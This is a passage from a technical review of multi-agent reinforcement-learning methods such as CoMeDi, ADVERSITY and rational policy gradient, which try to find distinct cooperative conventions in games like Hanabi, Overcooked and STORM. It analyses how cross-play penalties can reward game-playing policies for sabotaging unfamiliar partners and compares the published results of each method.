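Training can build such a routine gradually. If a stranger takes a slightly different route, the policy encounters situations that occur only in cross-play, and lowering the return there improves its objective. Training then also rewards making strangers easier to recognise. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) reports the same behaviour in its experiments, where policies ended games early by deliberately playing unplayable cards.

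### Mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues designed CoMeDi to keep the cross-play penalty but make handshakes unprofitable. It trains policies one at a time and freezes each before starting the next. Ordinary self-play produces the first policy. For each later policy π, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Pair π with every earlier policy for a fixed number of games, and let π* be the one it scores highest with.
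2. Collect games of π with its own copy, games of π with π*, and mixed-play games.
3. Adjust π to reduce the loss

L(π) = −J(π, π) + αJ(π, π*) − βJ_M(π, π*)

Here α does the same job as λ in LIPO, J_M is the return from mixed-play, and β is its weight.

A mixed-play game has two phases, and the algorithm switches from the first to the second at a random time. Before the switch, it randomly selects π or π* to choose each player's action at each step, and it discards these steps. After the switch, π controls both players until the end, and the algorithm trains on these steps as if the game had started at the switch.

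Suppose a mixed-play game reaches a state where the plate is still on the counter, and then π takes over both cooks. If π responds to the untouched plate by doing nothing, it loses reward when playing with its own copy. It can no longer use the plate to predict whether cooperation will be rewarded or penalised.

A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows when this is enough. Suppose that sabotage in some situation lowers the score by G points whoever the partner is. The situation arises in a fraction x of cross-play games and in the second phase of a fraction m of mixed-play games. Sabotage changes the loss by −αxG + βmG, so it reduces the loss only if αx > βm. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, which Sarkar and colleagues suggest as defaults, x has to be more than twice m. This is quite possible early in a game. If the switch is equally likely at every step of a 200-step game, only 5% of mixed-play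 games have reached the second phase by step 10.

Setting β too high can instead lead π to play like π*, because π* helps to create the states where the second phase begins, and playing like π* is an easy way to do well from them. Sarkar and colleagues advise setting β so that the mixed-play score is slightly below half the self-play score. On average about half the game remains after the switch, so a score near half means that π can carry on smoothly from most states.

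Mixed-play also relies on the assumption that repeating a handshake reduces reward. If players can signal throughout the game without losing reward, two copies of π can identify each other again after the switch, and π can keep sabotaging any partner that does not answer. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that designers remove such signals or give different signals different penalties.

### Balance Beam

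Sarkar and colleagues tested mixed-play in a small game in which sabotage is easy to see. Two players start at random places on a line of five. In each of two rounds, both must move one or two places left or right at the same time. They earn 1 point if they land on the same place, so a perfect score is 2. Otherwise, they lose a fifth of a point for each place of distance between them. If a player steps off the line, the game ends with a penalty of 1 point for each round not yet completed.

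There are 25 combinations of starting places. In 12 of them, there is only one place that both players can reach, so any two competent players should meet there. In the other 13, they have a choice. For example, players at the second and third places can meet at the first or the fourth. Sarkar and colleagues wrote two test partners by hand, one that breaks such ties to the left and one that breaks them to the right.

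Ordinary self-play produced a policy with a perfect score. It averaged 1.368 with the right-biased partner and 0.384 with the left-biased one. They then trained a second policy against it with α = 0.3 and four values of β:

| β | Self-play | Cross-play with first policy | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Perfect cross-play games | Score with left-biased partner | Score with right-biased partner |
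|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% | 1.128 | −0.656 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% | 1.272 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 1.384 | 0.128 |
| 1.0 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% | 1.232 | 0.160 |

Without mixed-play, a player stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games, which no sensible convention would call for. A mixed-play weight of 0.25 stopped this, but the policy did not reach a perfect self-play score. At 0.5, the policy scored perfectly with a copy of itself but only 0.2 with the first policy. At 1.0, it followed the same path as the first policy in 24% of games.

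Cross-play scores alone would be a poor way to rank these policies by novelty. The policy trained with β = 0 plays worst and is the only one that steps off the line, yet it would rank as the most novel because it has the lowest cross-play score.

The objective rewards sabotage, but that does not fully explain that policy. With α = 0.3 and no mixed-play, the policy scores 1.616 + 0.3 × 0.392, or about 1.73, on its own objective. The policy trained with β = 0.5 would score 2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.94 on the same objective, so training without mixed-play missed a better solution. Mixed-play may have helped both by removing the reward for sabotage and by making training easier.

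The successful policy may not be a new plan either. The first policy does well with the right-biased partner and badly with the left-biased one, and the policy trained with β = 0.5 does the reverse, with similar scores. Reversing the line leaves the rules of the game unchanged, so the new convention looks much like a mirror image of the old one. Having both is useful when training a generalist, but mixed-play does not distinguish new plans from relabelled ones.

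### The study with 25 people

Sarkar and colleagues then asked whether CoMeDi produces better partners for people. For Overcooked, they built three pools of eight policies, one using ADAP (the method that rewards differences in behaviour), one using CoMeDi, and one using CoMeDi without mixed-play. On each pool they trained one generalist, which learned to imitate the pool's policies and to score well with a copy of itself. They trained a fourth agent by ordinary self-play.

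The 25 participants, recruited online, played two 40-second games with each agent in each of two layouts. The table gives the average scores, along with the agents' scores with their own copies in Coordination Ring:

| Agent | Cramped Room, with people | Coordination Ring, with people | Coordination Ring, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 | 3.47 |
| ADAP | 3.36 | 2.24 | 1.90 |
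| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 4.28 | 2.48 | 3.06 |
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 | 5.36 |

CoMeDi beat the other agents in both layouts, and the differences were statistically significant. In Coordination Ring it also beat an expert human, who averaged 3.25 with eight other people, though this difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). Participants also rated CoMeDi highest on every survey question.

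The two versions of CoMeDi differ only in β, so the study is good evidence that mixed-play improves a pool for training generalists, but weaker evidence that the improvement comes from new conventions. In Coordination Ring, policies in the pool without mixed-play scored between 2.75 and 4.56 with their own copies, while every policy in the full CoMeDi pool scored at least 4.92. The generalist trained on the full pool was therefore imitating better policies. Mixed-play also exposes policies to more states, which can help them play with unfamiliar partners even when no handshake exists.

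Sarkar and colleagues used a classifier to match the agent's observations in these games to conventions in the pool. It linked most participants in Coordination Ring to the first convention, which was the ordinary self-play policy, so the diversity term had no part in producing it. However, only 2,349 of 5,000 observations matched any convention with a probability above 50%, and no participant followed one convention throughout.

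In Cramped Room, the classifier matched 16 participants most often to the fifth convention, eight to the second and one to the sixth. The diversity term helped produce these conventions. But a match shows only that the game looked like one between followers of that convention, not that an agent would have failed without knowing it. Sarkar and colleagues also note that Cramped Room depends less on conventions than Coordination Ring does.

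Tests with trained partners gave less consistent results. When Sarkar and colleagues paired the agents with a partner trained on a model of human play, CoMeDi outscored ordinary self-play in Coordination Ring, averaging 3.43 to 2.38, but scored lower in Asymmetric Advantages, averaging 2.94 to 4.52. Sarkar and colleagues attribute some of the variation to partners whose conventions happened to match an agent's.

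### Sabotage without recognising the partner

Sarkar and colleagues advise that mixed-play is unnecessary in games where players cannot see their partner's actions, because handshakes are impossible there. Lauffer and colleagues object that sabotage does not require a handshake. In their matrix game, each player chooses once, without learning anything about the partner. A column player that picks D does so with every partner, and the cross-play penalty still rewards that choice. Hiding the partner's identity cannot prevent this, because the game never reveals it in the first place.

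The objection does not apply to every such game. In Blind Bandits, the G convention already scores 0 in cross-play with the S convention. This is the lowest score in the game, so sabotage cannot reduce it.

In the matrix game, the outcome depends on the order of training. If CoMeDi finds A and C first, the best second team is B and E, which earns 1 with itself and 0 with the first team, so no sabotage occurs. Self-play would probably find A and C first, because A averages about 0.63 with a partner that picks columns at random, while B averages 0.

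If CoMeDi finds B and E first, sabotage becomes possible. As published, the algorithm always mixes the first move, so in a one-move game mixed-play has no effect. Even if the switch could come before that move, mixed-play would only be self-play under another name, and β would just add to the weight on self-play. If the cross-play score is the average of the two mixed pairings, the choice for the second team is between

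(1 + β) × 1 − α × 0 for A and C

(1 + β) × 0.9 + α × 0.5 for A and D

D scores higher if α > 0.2(1 + β). With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.4, so the team sabotages. Raising β above 1.5 would prevent this, but it would also make CoMeDi reject some real conventions. Suppose an existing convention earns 1 and an incompatible one earns 0.8. Copying the existing convention scores (1 + β) − α and learning the new one scores 0.8(1 + β), so the new convention scores higher only if α > 0.2(1 + β). This is the same condition as for D, so any values of α and β that exclude the saboteur also exclude the new convention.

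Lauffer and colleagues also describe a larger matrix in which each team has its own way of hurting the other at some loss of reward to itself. Both teams end up earning 0.9 with themselves and −1 with each other. Training the teams in a different order would not help, because whichever team trains second has a harmful action available.

The objection is therefore correct about the objective. Mixed-play can make strangers hard to recognise, but it leaves the reward for hurting them in place. A policy that cannot recognise strangers can only sabotage them by using the harmful action with its own partner too. If the action lowers the pair's score, retraining one player against the other will reveal it, because the retrained player will score higher by dropping the action. A policy that uses a handshake can pass this test because it behaves well with its usual partner.

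The argument from a single observation also doesn't explain CoMeDi's failures in larger games. Lauffer and colleagues found that CoMeDi policies in Cramped Room and in STORM, a grid game about collecting matching coins, cooperated with copies of themselves and sabotaged other partners. The policies must therefore have been reacting to something that distinguished their copies from other partners, despite mixed-play.

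## The Hanabi experiments that claimed novel equilibria

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, by Brandon Cui, Andrei Lupu and four co-authors, introduced ADVERSITY, a training method that makes it hard for a policy to recognise an unfamiliar partner and, by the end of training, no longer rewards it for sabotaging one. The team trained policies to score poorly when paired with a given Hanabi policy, then gradually removed the diversity term that rewarded this. Most of the policies still scored poorly with it afterwards, and the team concluded that they "truly obtain novel equilibria".

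### Why Hanabi players need conventions

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or rank in the partner's hand. A played card scores a point if it is next in its colour's stack. Otherwise the team loses a life, and it scores 0 if it loses all three. Discarding a card recovers a hint token.

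Bard and colleagues point out that hints are too scarce to tell players everything about their cards, so successful teams also communicate through their choice of actions. A green hint always shows that a card is green, which researchers call grounded information. If a team's convention is to give colour hints only for playable cards, the hint also shows that the card is playable, but a player who doesn't know the convention would learn only that it is green.

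### Off-belief learning step by step

Off-belief learning, which ADVERSITY builds on, treats past actions as the choices of a fixed policy π₀, usually random play. The new policy, π₁, expects both players to follow π₁ from now on. In Hanabi, each training step works like this:

1. The new policy plays a real game, and the current player chooses an action.
2. A belief model guesses which cards the player holds. This is a neural network that has learned from games played by π₀.
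3. The program swaps the player's real cards for the guessed ones and applies the same action in this imagined game. The partner replies using the new policy.
4. The algorithm updates its estimate of the action's value from the imagined game, and the real game continues with the real cards.

The estimate in the last step moves towards

r′ₜ + γr′ₜ₊₁ + γ²V(h′ₜ₊₂)

Here r′ₜ and r′ₜ₊₁ are the rewards from the two imagined moves, and V is the estimated value of the history the player would then have.

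Suppose a player receives a green hint about a card that is playable in a quarter of the hands that fit what the player knows. A random partner would give this hint equally often whether or not the card was playable, so the probability stays at 1/4. A policy trained on this belief, called level 1, has no reason to treat the hint as a sign that the card is playable. Level 2 is trained as if level 1 had chosen the past actions. If level 1 gives the hint for 60% of playable cards and 20% of unplayable ones, the probability rises to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.15), or 1/2. Each level can therefore build on the conventions of the level below.

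In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues prove that, in theory, every run reaches the same policy at a given level. Since π₀ fixes the beliefs about the past, the best final move in each situation follows from those beliefs, then the best move before it, and so on back to the start. A little randomness in the policy settles ties. The proof requires players to move one at a time, so in the driving game, where both choose at once, off-belief learning could still settle on either side.

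Hu and colleagues trained four levels in Hanabi, with five seeds each, and tested the resulting policies with three others. Rank Bot, trained with Other-Play, uses rank hints to signal that its partner should play a card. Color Bot uses colour hints because it received extra reward for them early in training. Clone Bot imitates human players.

| Level | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
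|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level-1 policy scores almost 21 points without conventions, and both the colour and the rank are known for more than 60% of the cards it plays. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores grows slightly at each level, from 0.07 to 0.34 points. In the Cat-Dog game, Hu and colleagues saw separate runs diverge at higher levels, because errors in rare situations grew from one level to the next.

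Higher levels also rely more on conventions. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a way to detect this reliance without training new policies, by checking whether Hanabi play departs from a literal reference. Fukushima and Puphal cite an earlier study in which measured reliance on convention rose from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5. ADVERSITY's policies had to differ from level 5, among other policies, so they had real conventions to avoid.

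### Reversing the reward for one move at a time

ADVERSITY takes a fixed reference policy μ and trains a new policy, called an adversary, to play well with its own copy and badly with μ. It follows off-belief learning except in a random fraction λ of the imagined moves. In those, μ's belief model guesses the cards, μ replies as the partner, and both rewards change sign. The value of action a after history h is therefore

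Q(h, a) = (1 − λ) × E_self[r + γr′ + γ²V] + λ × E_μ[−r − γr′ + γ²V]

E_self is the average over imagined moves with the adversary's own copy, and E_μ the average over those with μ.

Under ADVERSITY, the adversary may face either partner after any history, so it cannot use a handshake to tell which reward applies. An action that loses G points with either partner changes the value by −(1 − λ)G + λG = −(1 − 2λ)G, which is always a decrease when λ is below one half. An action that loses g points with the adversary's own copy and h points with μ raises the value only if λh > (1 − λ)g.

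The ADVERSITY team trained seven levels for each adversary. They set λ to 0.25 at level 1, lowered it by 0.08 per level to 0.01 at level 4, and set it to 0 for levels 5 to 7. Those last three levels are therefore ordinary off-belief learning, except that level 5 was trained with beliefs about the past that assume level 4's play, and level 4 had trained with a small diversity term.

### Can sabotage survive when λ is zero?

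Lauffer and colleagues base their objection to cross-play penalties on an action that lowers the score by 0.1 with a team's usual partner and by 1 with a stranger. If this were a single-move choice under ADVERSITY, sabotage would increase the objective when λ > 0.1(1 − λ), or λ above about 0.091. It would do so at levels 1 and 2, narrowly fail to at level 3, and bring no benefit at levels 5 to 7. The objection applies to the early levels but not to the objective that produced the final policies.

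Even so, a refusal to cooperate can carry over to later levels. In the two-stage handshake game, suppose level 4 is Handshake-a, which idles after mismatched signals. The players now choose between Work and Idle in turn, but the second player cannot see the first player's choice. At level 5, the second player assumes that the first has idled, as Handshake-a would, so working would earn −1 and idling 0. The first player expects the second to idle and idles too. The same reasoning applies at every later level, so the handshake persists even though λ is zero.

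If the second player can see the first player's choice, the handshake disappears in one level. Joining a partner who works earns the second player 10 instead of −1, so the second player will join, and the first player therefore works. ADVERSITY requires games such as Hanabi, in which players take turns and see each other's actions. But Hanabi's cards are hidden, so what an action means can still depend on beliefs from an earlier level.

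The theory of off-belief learning does not settle whether the final policies are equilibria. Hu and colleagues prove that a policy is close to a subgame perfect equilibrium if further levels stop changing it, but all the reported results for ADVERSITY come from level 7, so they don't show whether the policy had stopped changing. The adversaries' self-play scores are more informative. They averaged 23.94 to 24.22 out of 25, so each adversary is close to a Nash equilibrium with its own copy, but saboteurs can also pass this test.

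### Comparing ADVERSITY with saboteurs

The ADVERSITY team used four reference policies, which were Rank Bot, Color Bot, Clone Bot and level 5 of off-belief learning, which they call OBL. For each one, they trained three adversaries with different seeds. For comparison, they trained the same number of policies with self-play worst response, a simpler version of LIPO. These baseline policies play 75% of their games with a copy of themselves and 25% with the reference policy. The sign of the reward is reversed throughout each game with the reference policy.

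| Reference policy | Self-play (baseline) | With reference (baseline) | Between seeds (baseline) | Self-play (ADVERSITY) | With reference (ADVERSITY) | Between seeds (ADVERSITY) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 23.86 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 24.22 | 1.94 | 24.09 |
| Color Bot | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.36 | 24.03 | 2.98 | 10.93 |
| Clone Bot | 23.90 | 0.00 | 6.22 | 23.94 | 7.48 | 21.38 |
| OBL | 23.82 | 0.00 | 3.39 | 24.11 | 9.07 | 8.33 |

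Self-play scores hardly separate the two methods, and the scores with the reference policy make the baseline look more novel. So the team counted sabotages, meaning cards that a policy played although the information it had already received showed that they were unplayable:

| Partner | Baseline | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 2.17 | 0.05 |
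| OBL | 2.04 | 0.09 |
| The three other reference policies | 1.57 | 0.05 |

These are averages per game. OBL makes 0.057 such plays per game with a copy of itself, so ADVERSITY's numbers are close to the normal rate of mistakes and risky bets. The baseline policies also sabotaged reference policies they had never trained with, which suggests they had learned to recognise any partner other than a copy of themselves.

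A low count rules out only the most obvious kind of sabotage, because the count excludes other harmful play. The baseline policies trained against Color Bot often played cards they had received no hint about, but the count excludes these plays because the cards might have been playable. It also excludes withholding useful hints and discarding a colour's only 5, which limits that stack to four points.

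The team also checked which player lost the lives. Out of three lives per game, the baseline policies were responsible for 2.67 and the ADVERSITY policies for 1.42, or about half. One would expect an even split if both players misread each other's signals. The even split is evidence against sabotage by one side, but two brittle policies might also make mistakes equally often.

Lauffer and colleagues cite *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* as an example of a diversity method that leads to sabotage. The counts support this for the paper's baseline, but not for ADVERSITY.

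Scores with third parties also differ between the two methods. The paper describes the baseline's scores as near zero with virtually every partner, but in its main matrix the baseline policies trained against Color Bot and Clone Bot scored about 10 with Rank Bot and about 9 with each other. All other cross-play scores involving baseline policies were below 2. ADVERSITY policies had a much wider range of scores, and some did well with partners they had never met. A policy that sabotaged every stranger or broke down whenever play became unfamiliar could not do this.

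### What agreement between seeds shows

The team treats agreement between seeds as a sign that an adversary's conventions follow from the reference policy rather than from accidents of training. The Rank Bot adversaries pass this test easily, scoring 24.09 points when paired across seeds and 24.22 in self-play. Their agreement also makes an arbitrary colour code unlikely, because separate runs would have to choose the same one of 120 colour permutations by chance.

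The baseline scored between 0.64 and 6.22 across seeds. This poor agreement does not imply sabotage, because ordinary self-play does little better in Hanabi even though it has no diversity term to reward sabotage.

Good agreement can also come from the training settings. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, studied the entropy bonus, a common addition to training that rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. They illustrate its effect with this matrix of shared rewards:

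| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a small bonus, some seeds learn action 1 and others action 2, so each scores 2 when paired with itself but may score −2 when paired with another seed. Once the bonus weight passes a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, all seeds learn action 3. Forkel and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus has a similar effect in any Dec-POMDP, under idealised learning conditions. In Hanabi, a weight of only 0.05 gave ordinary independent PPO almost perfect agreement between seeds. In Yokai, a bonus large enough to make every seed agree produced extremely poor policies. Agreement between seeds therefore shows that a training procedure is consistent, but not that the game has only one good plan or that the learned plan is good.

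Three seeds is also a small sample. If training were equally likely to end in either of two conventions, all three seeds would match 25% of the time, while eight seeds would all match less than 1% of the time. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to form several clusters, so an experiment needs enough seeds to find them all. The three Color Bot adversaries are an example. Their pairs score 21.15, 8.67 and 2.97, so the average of 10.93 describes none of them. The two seeds in the highest-scoring pair may well have found the same convention.

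Wolski and colleagues also tested whether seeds are a good substitute for separate implementations. They trained policies with 22 versions of an Other-Play program and kept the 11 versions that learned Yokai well enough. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions. This suggests that agreement between seeds can carry over to other implementations of Other-Play, but they leave the question open for off-belief learning.

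The theory gives another reason to be careful with the Color Bot and OBL adversaries. At each level, the reference policy and the beliefs about the past are fixed in principle, so the backward argument for off-belief learning should apply to ADVERSITY too. Apart from ties, every seed should then reach the same policy, so disagreement between seeds would point to training errors, even if some of the resulting policies do follow new conventions.

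### New compared with which policies?

The paper's appendix gives scores for all sixteen policies, the four references and the twelve adversaries. Averaging them over the three seeds in each group gives this table:

| | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot | With OBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBL | 12.21 | 22.52 | 15.90 | 24.35 (own copy) |
| Rank Bot adversaries | 1.94 | 19.98 | 10.09 | 20.21 |
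| Color Bot adversaries | 6.78 | 2.98 | 5.64 | 7.62 |
| Clone Bot adversaries | 8.24 | 5.91 | 7.48 | 13.31 |
| OBL adversaries | 5.34 | 6.56 | 7.08 | 9.07 |

OBL never had a diversity term, so its row shows roughly what ADVERSITY would have produced without one, although OBL has five levels and the adversaries have seven. OBL scores 22.52 with Color Bot, while the policies trained to clash with Color Bot average 2.98. Three later levels without the diversity term did not undo this difference. This is good evidence that the early levels led training to different policies, and that these policies had no strong incentive to change back.

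The Rank Bot adversaries are new only by comparison with Rank Bot, their reference policy. They score about 20 on average with both Color Bot and OBL, and the team found that they consistently use colour to indicate playable cards, much as Color Bot does. Researchers who already had Color Bot would therefore have learned little about Hanabi from them.

The Clone Bot adversaries agree with each other, but they are not especially incompatible with Clone Bot. They average 7.48 with it and only 5.91 with Color Bot, which they were not trained to be incompatible with. Rank Bot, which had no diversity term, scores only 9.25 with Clone Bot. Two of the three adversaries do moderately well with OBL, at 16.45 and 14.50, while the third scores 8.98.

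The two Color Bot adversaries that score 21.15 together are stronger evidence of a new convention. They score only 9.17 and 3.15 with Rank Bot, which suggests that training them to avoid colour signals did not simply lead them to rediscover its use of ranks. Neither reaches 10 with any of the four references. But one does better than the other with unfamiliar partners, scoring 8.82 to the other's 2.48 with OBL, and about 13 to 6 with the Clone Bot adversaries. If both follow the same convention, something else must explain part of the weaker one's low scores, and brittleness is an obvious candidate.

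The three OBL adversaries score 1.67, 20.00 and 5.53 with OBL, so their average is misleading. The policy that scores 20.00 works well with OBL, although the diversity term rewarded it for being incompatible. The one that scores 5.53 earns about 15 with the Rank Bot adversaries, so it is not new compared with the whole set. The one that scores 1.67 gets at most 5.33 with any policy outside its own group, and 2.17 and 8.86 with the other OBL adversaries. It looks the most novel of the twelve and is also the least reproducible. The paper's main matrix includes one seed from each group, and this policy is the only OBL adversary shown there.

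Any such ranking depends on the reference set. Adding the first Rank Bot adversary to the set would make the other two look like copies of it, and adding one of the two matching Color Bot adversaries would make the other look like a copy. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) reports a similar problem in Hanabi, where results on how well policies adapt to new partners varied with the choice of partners.

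### Belief models outside familiar play

Sarkar and colleagues consider ADVERSITY a strong choice for games like Hanabi, where many different hands can fit the same history. They note that it would not help in games where some observations can arise only in cross-play, because those observations would have no self-play history to reinterpret.

Hanabi has a milder version of this problem. ADVERSITY uses μ's belief model to interpret the adversary's actions as if μ had chosen them, but the adversary learns to do things that μ rarely does. Cui, Hu and colleagues, in *Off-Team Learning* (2022), warn that belief models become unreliable when they interpret play by a policy other than the one they learned from. They tested this in a harder version of Hanabi, with two lives and no filter to remove impossible hands. An ordinary belief model predicted a possible hand on only about 83% of moves. Training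 the model on a wider range of games raised this to more than 99.5%.

The ADVERSITY team allowed ten guesses per move, and all ten failed to produce a possible hand less than 1% of the time. But even a possible hand may be one that μ would almost never hold after those actions. If the guesses are poor, the adversary learns to be incompatible with a distorted version of μ. This might explain why one of the OBL adversaries scored 20.00 with OBL, though the published results don't test it.

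Cui and colleagues also warn that policies can fail with an unfamiliar partner, so the low scores in the final matrix could come partly from confusion. Discards may be one source of this confusion. OBL often discards a card after its partner has discarded one, whereas the OBL adversaries discard their last card to tell the partner to play. An adversary that mistook one of OBL's routine discards for this signal could lose a life by playing an unsuitable card, even if it was not sabotaging the game. If such misreadings caused most of the lost lives, the mistakes should cluster just after these discards. The team has released the policies, so other researchers can check.

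## Requiring every policy to be a best response to some partner

Mixed-play and ADVERSITY are meant to prevent sabotage by making it hard for a policy to detect an unfamiliar partner. At NeurIPS 2025, Lauffer and colleagues presented a method that instead restricts which policies training can produce. Each policy's behaviour must be the best choice with at least one possible partner, though the policy may still learn to score badly with others.

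### The rationality constraint

The method's formal basis is called rationality-preserving policy optimisation. If O(a) is the training objective for policy a, such as a low score for some other policy, the constrained problem is

maximise O(a), where a is a best response to at least one partner b

The partner b can be any policy that the game allows, and a need never meet it after training.

Lauffer and colleagues illustrate the constraint with the game in which ordinary adversarial training fails because the adversary always takes an action that costs a point. The victim picks a row and the adversary a column:

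| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the victim plays A with probability p, C earns p on average, D earns 1 − p and E earns −1. E is never the best response, so the constraint rules it out. When the victim always plays A, the most harmful action left is D, which is the best response to a victim that plays B. The victim can earn more by playing B more often, but once it plays B more than half the time, C becomes more harmful than D. Training has only one equilibrium, where the victim plays A and B equally often and earns 0.5 with any adversary that meets the constraint.

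The robust victim earns 0.5 with every partner, less than the 1 that a victim that always plays A earns with a partner that plays C. The robust victim does not depend on either convention, but it does not learn to follow its partner's convention, because the game ends after one simultaneous choice.

In zero-sum games, the constraint changes nothing. An adversary that minimises the victim's reward also maximises its own, so it is already a best response to the victim.

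The constraint can also remove false conventions. In another of the paper's games, the column player has an action, E, that is best with every partner:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Suppose that training rewards two teams for their self-play scores minus 0.25 times their cross-play scores. If one team plays A and C and the other plays B and D, each earns 0.9 with itself and 0 with the other, so each team's objective is 0.9. If both column players choose E, every pairing earns 1, but the objective falls to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Unconstrained diversity training therefore favours the teams that look different, even though they earn a tenth less in self-play. Requiring every policy to be a best response to some partner leaves the column players only E, which removes the apparent second convention. The same reasoning excludes the dominated action that defeats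 mixed-play.

### Training with a manipulator

No learning algorithm can check a policy against every possible partner. Rational policy gradient (RPG) instead trains a suitable partner alongside each policy that has an adversarial objective. The policy, called the base agent, learns only to score well with this partner, called its manipulator. The manipulator learns to play in whatever way leads the base agent towards the adversarial objective, and researchers discard it after training. (The initials RPG also stand for a different method, reward-randomized policy gradient, from Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*.)

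Each update has five steps:

1. Copy the base agents.
2. Let each copy play with its manipulator and take one or more learning steps towards a higher return.
3. Play the updated copies with one another and measure the adversarial objective.
4. Adjust each manipulator so that its base agent's learning would improve that objective.
5. Give each original base agent one ordinary learning step with its adjusted manipulator.

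Adjusting the manipulator takes an unusual calculation, because it does not play in the games that determine the adversarial objective. It affects them only through what the base agent learns. Write θ for the base agent's parameters and M for the manipulator's. A learning step of size α gives

θ′ = θ + α∇_θ J(θ, M)

so θ′ depends on M. The algorithm calculates how a small change in M would alter θ′, and how that would alter the objective O(θ′). This technique is known as opponent shaping.

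A simplified calculation for the first matrix, not in the paper, shows how it works. Suppose the victim always plays A. The adversary's base agent plays C with probability p and D otherwise, and its manipulator takes the victim's seat and plays A with probability m. Together they earn

J = mp + (1 − m)(1 − p)

Raising p changes this return at a rate of 2m − 1, so a learning step gives p′ = p + α(2m − 1). The victim's reward with the updated adversary is p′. To reduce it, the manipulator lowers m, and once m is below 1/2 the base agent learns to play D. That agent ends up earning 1 with its manipulator and 0 with the victim. No manipulator could have taught it to play E, because playing E more often lowers the return at every value of m.

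In larger games the algorithm has to estimate all this from sampled games. The usual reinforcement learning loss would not preserve the manipulator's influence on the learning step, so Lauffer and colleagues use one that does, called Loaded DiCE. Looking ahead several learning steps also helps. In the first matrix, the victim's strategy tends to oscillate between A and B, but with enough lookahead it settles on the equal mixture.

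A manipulator could also exploit brittleness. If the base agent only ever trained with its manipulator, it might score badly with others simply because they led it into unfamiliar states. The remedy is partner-play regularisation, which adds some games with the partners the base agent will face when the objective is measured. With a small weight ε, the base agent maximises

(1 − ε)J(a, manipulator) + εJ(a, other agent)

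The weight was 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi, 0.15 in STORM and 0 in the matrix games. Lauffer and colleagues found that weights of 0.05 to 0.1 were better for producing different policies and weights of 0.1 to 0.2 were better for producing robust ones. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

### Different coins in STORM

In STORM, two agents move around a grid collecting red and green coins, and each sees only a small area in front of it. When they are close together, they can interact. The game then randomly draws one coin from each agent's collection, and both agents earn 1 if the colours match.

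Lauffer and colleagues used RPG to train two agents for high self-play and low cross-play scores. After about 10,000 episodes, the manipulators had led the agents to collect different colours, and the cross-play score dropped but never reached zero. When paired, each agent began with its own colour, then responded to the mismatch by picking up a matching coin. This only partly repairs the mistake, because the coins an agent has already collected stay in its collection. For example, if one agent has a single green coin and the other has one of each colour, the draw produces a match half the time.

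This behaviour is good evidence that the agents' conventions really differ, because the agents start with incompatible plans and still try to cooperate. But if swapping red and green leaves the rules unchanged, the two plans differ only in their labels.

CoMeDi, the method that uses mixed-play, quickly drove the cross-play score to zero in the same game. A zero could mean that its agents never learned to adapt, so Lauffer and colleagues added an easy way to do harm by taking 0.1 from both agents for every step that either spent in the top-left square. CoMeDi's agents went there in cross-play and earned large negative scores, while agents trained with RPG avoided the square with every partner. This is stronger evidence of sabotage than the original zero, because an agent that merely stuck to its own colour would have no reason to go there.

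### How little Cramped Room requires

The results in Overcooked's Cramped Room differ much more between methods:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

Adversarial diversity uses the same kind of objective as LIPO. A score of 240 means twelve deliveries per game, while 1.25 means one delivery every sixteen games. When paired with anyone other than a copy of themselves, agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser, which stopped their partner from finishing any soup.

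Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room holds very little real diversity. The RPG agents ended up fully compatible even though the diversity term still rewarded them for incompatibility. But failing to find a second convention is weak evidence that none exists, unless the search would have found one that did. Partner-play also makes a second convention harder to find, because it rewards the two agents for cooperating with each other. Since the agents had practised together, their score of 240 is not quite a cross-play score in the usual sense.

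Other evidence supports this. Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play policies had not trained together, yet the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores in Cramped Room was so small that state augmentation had little room to reduce it.

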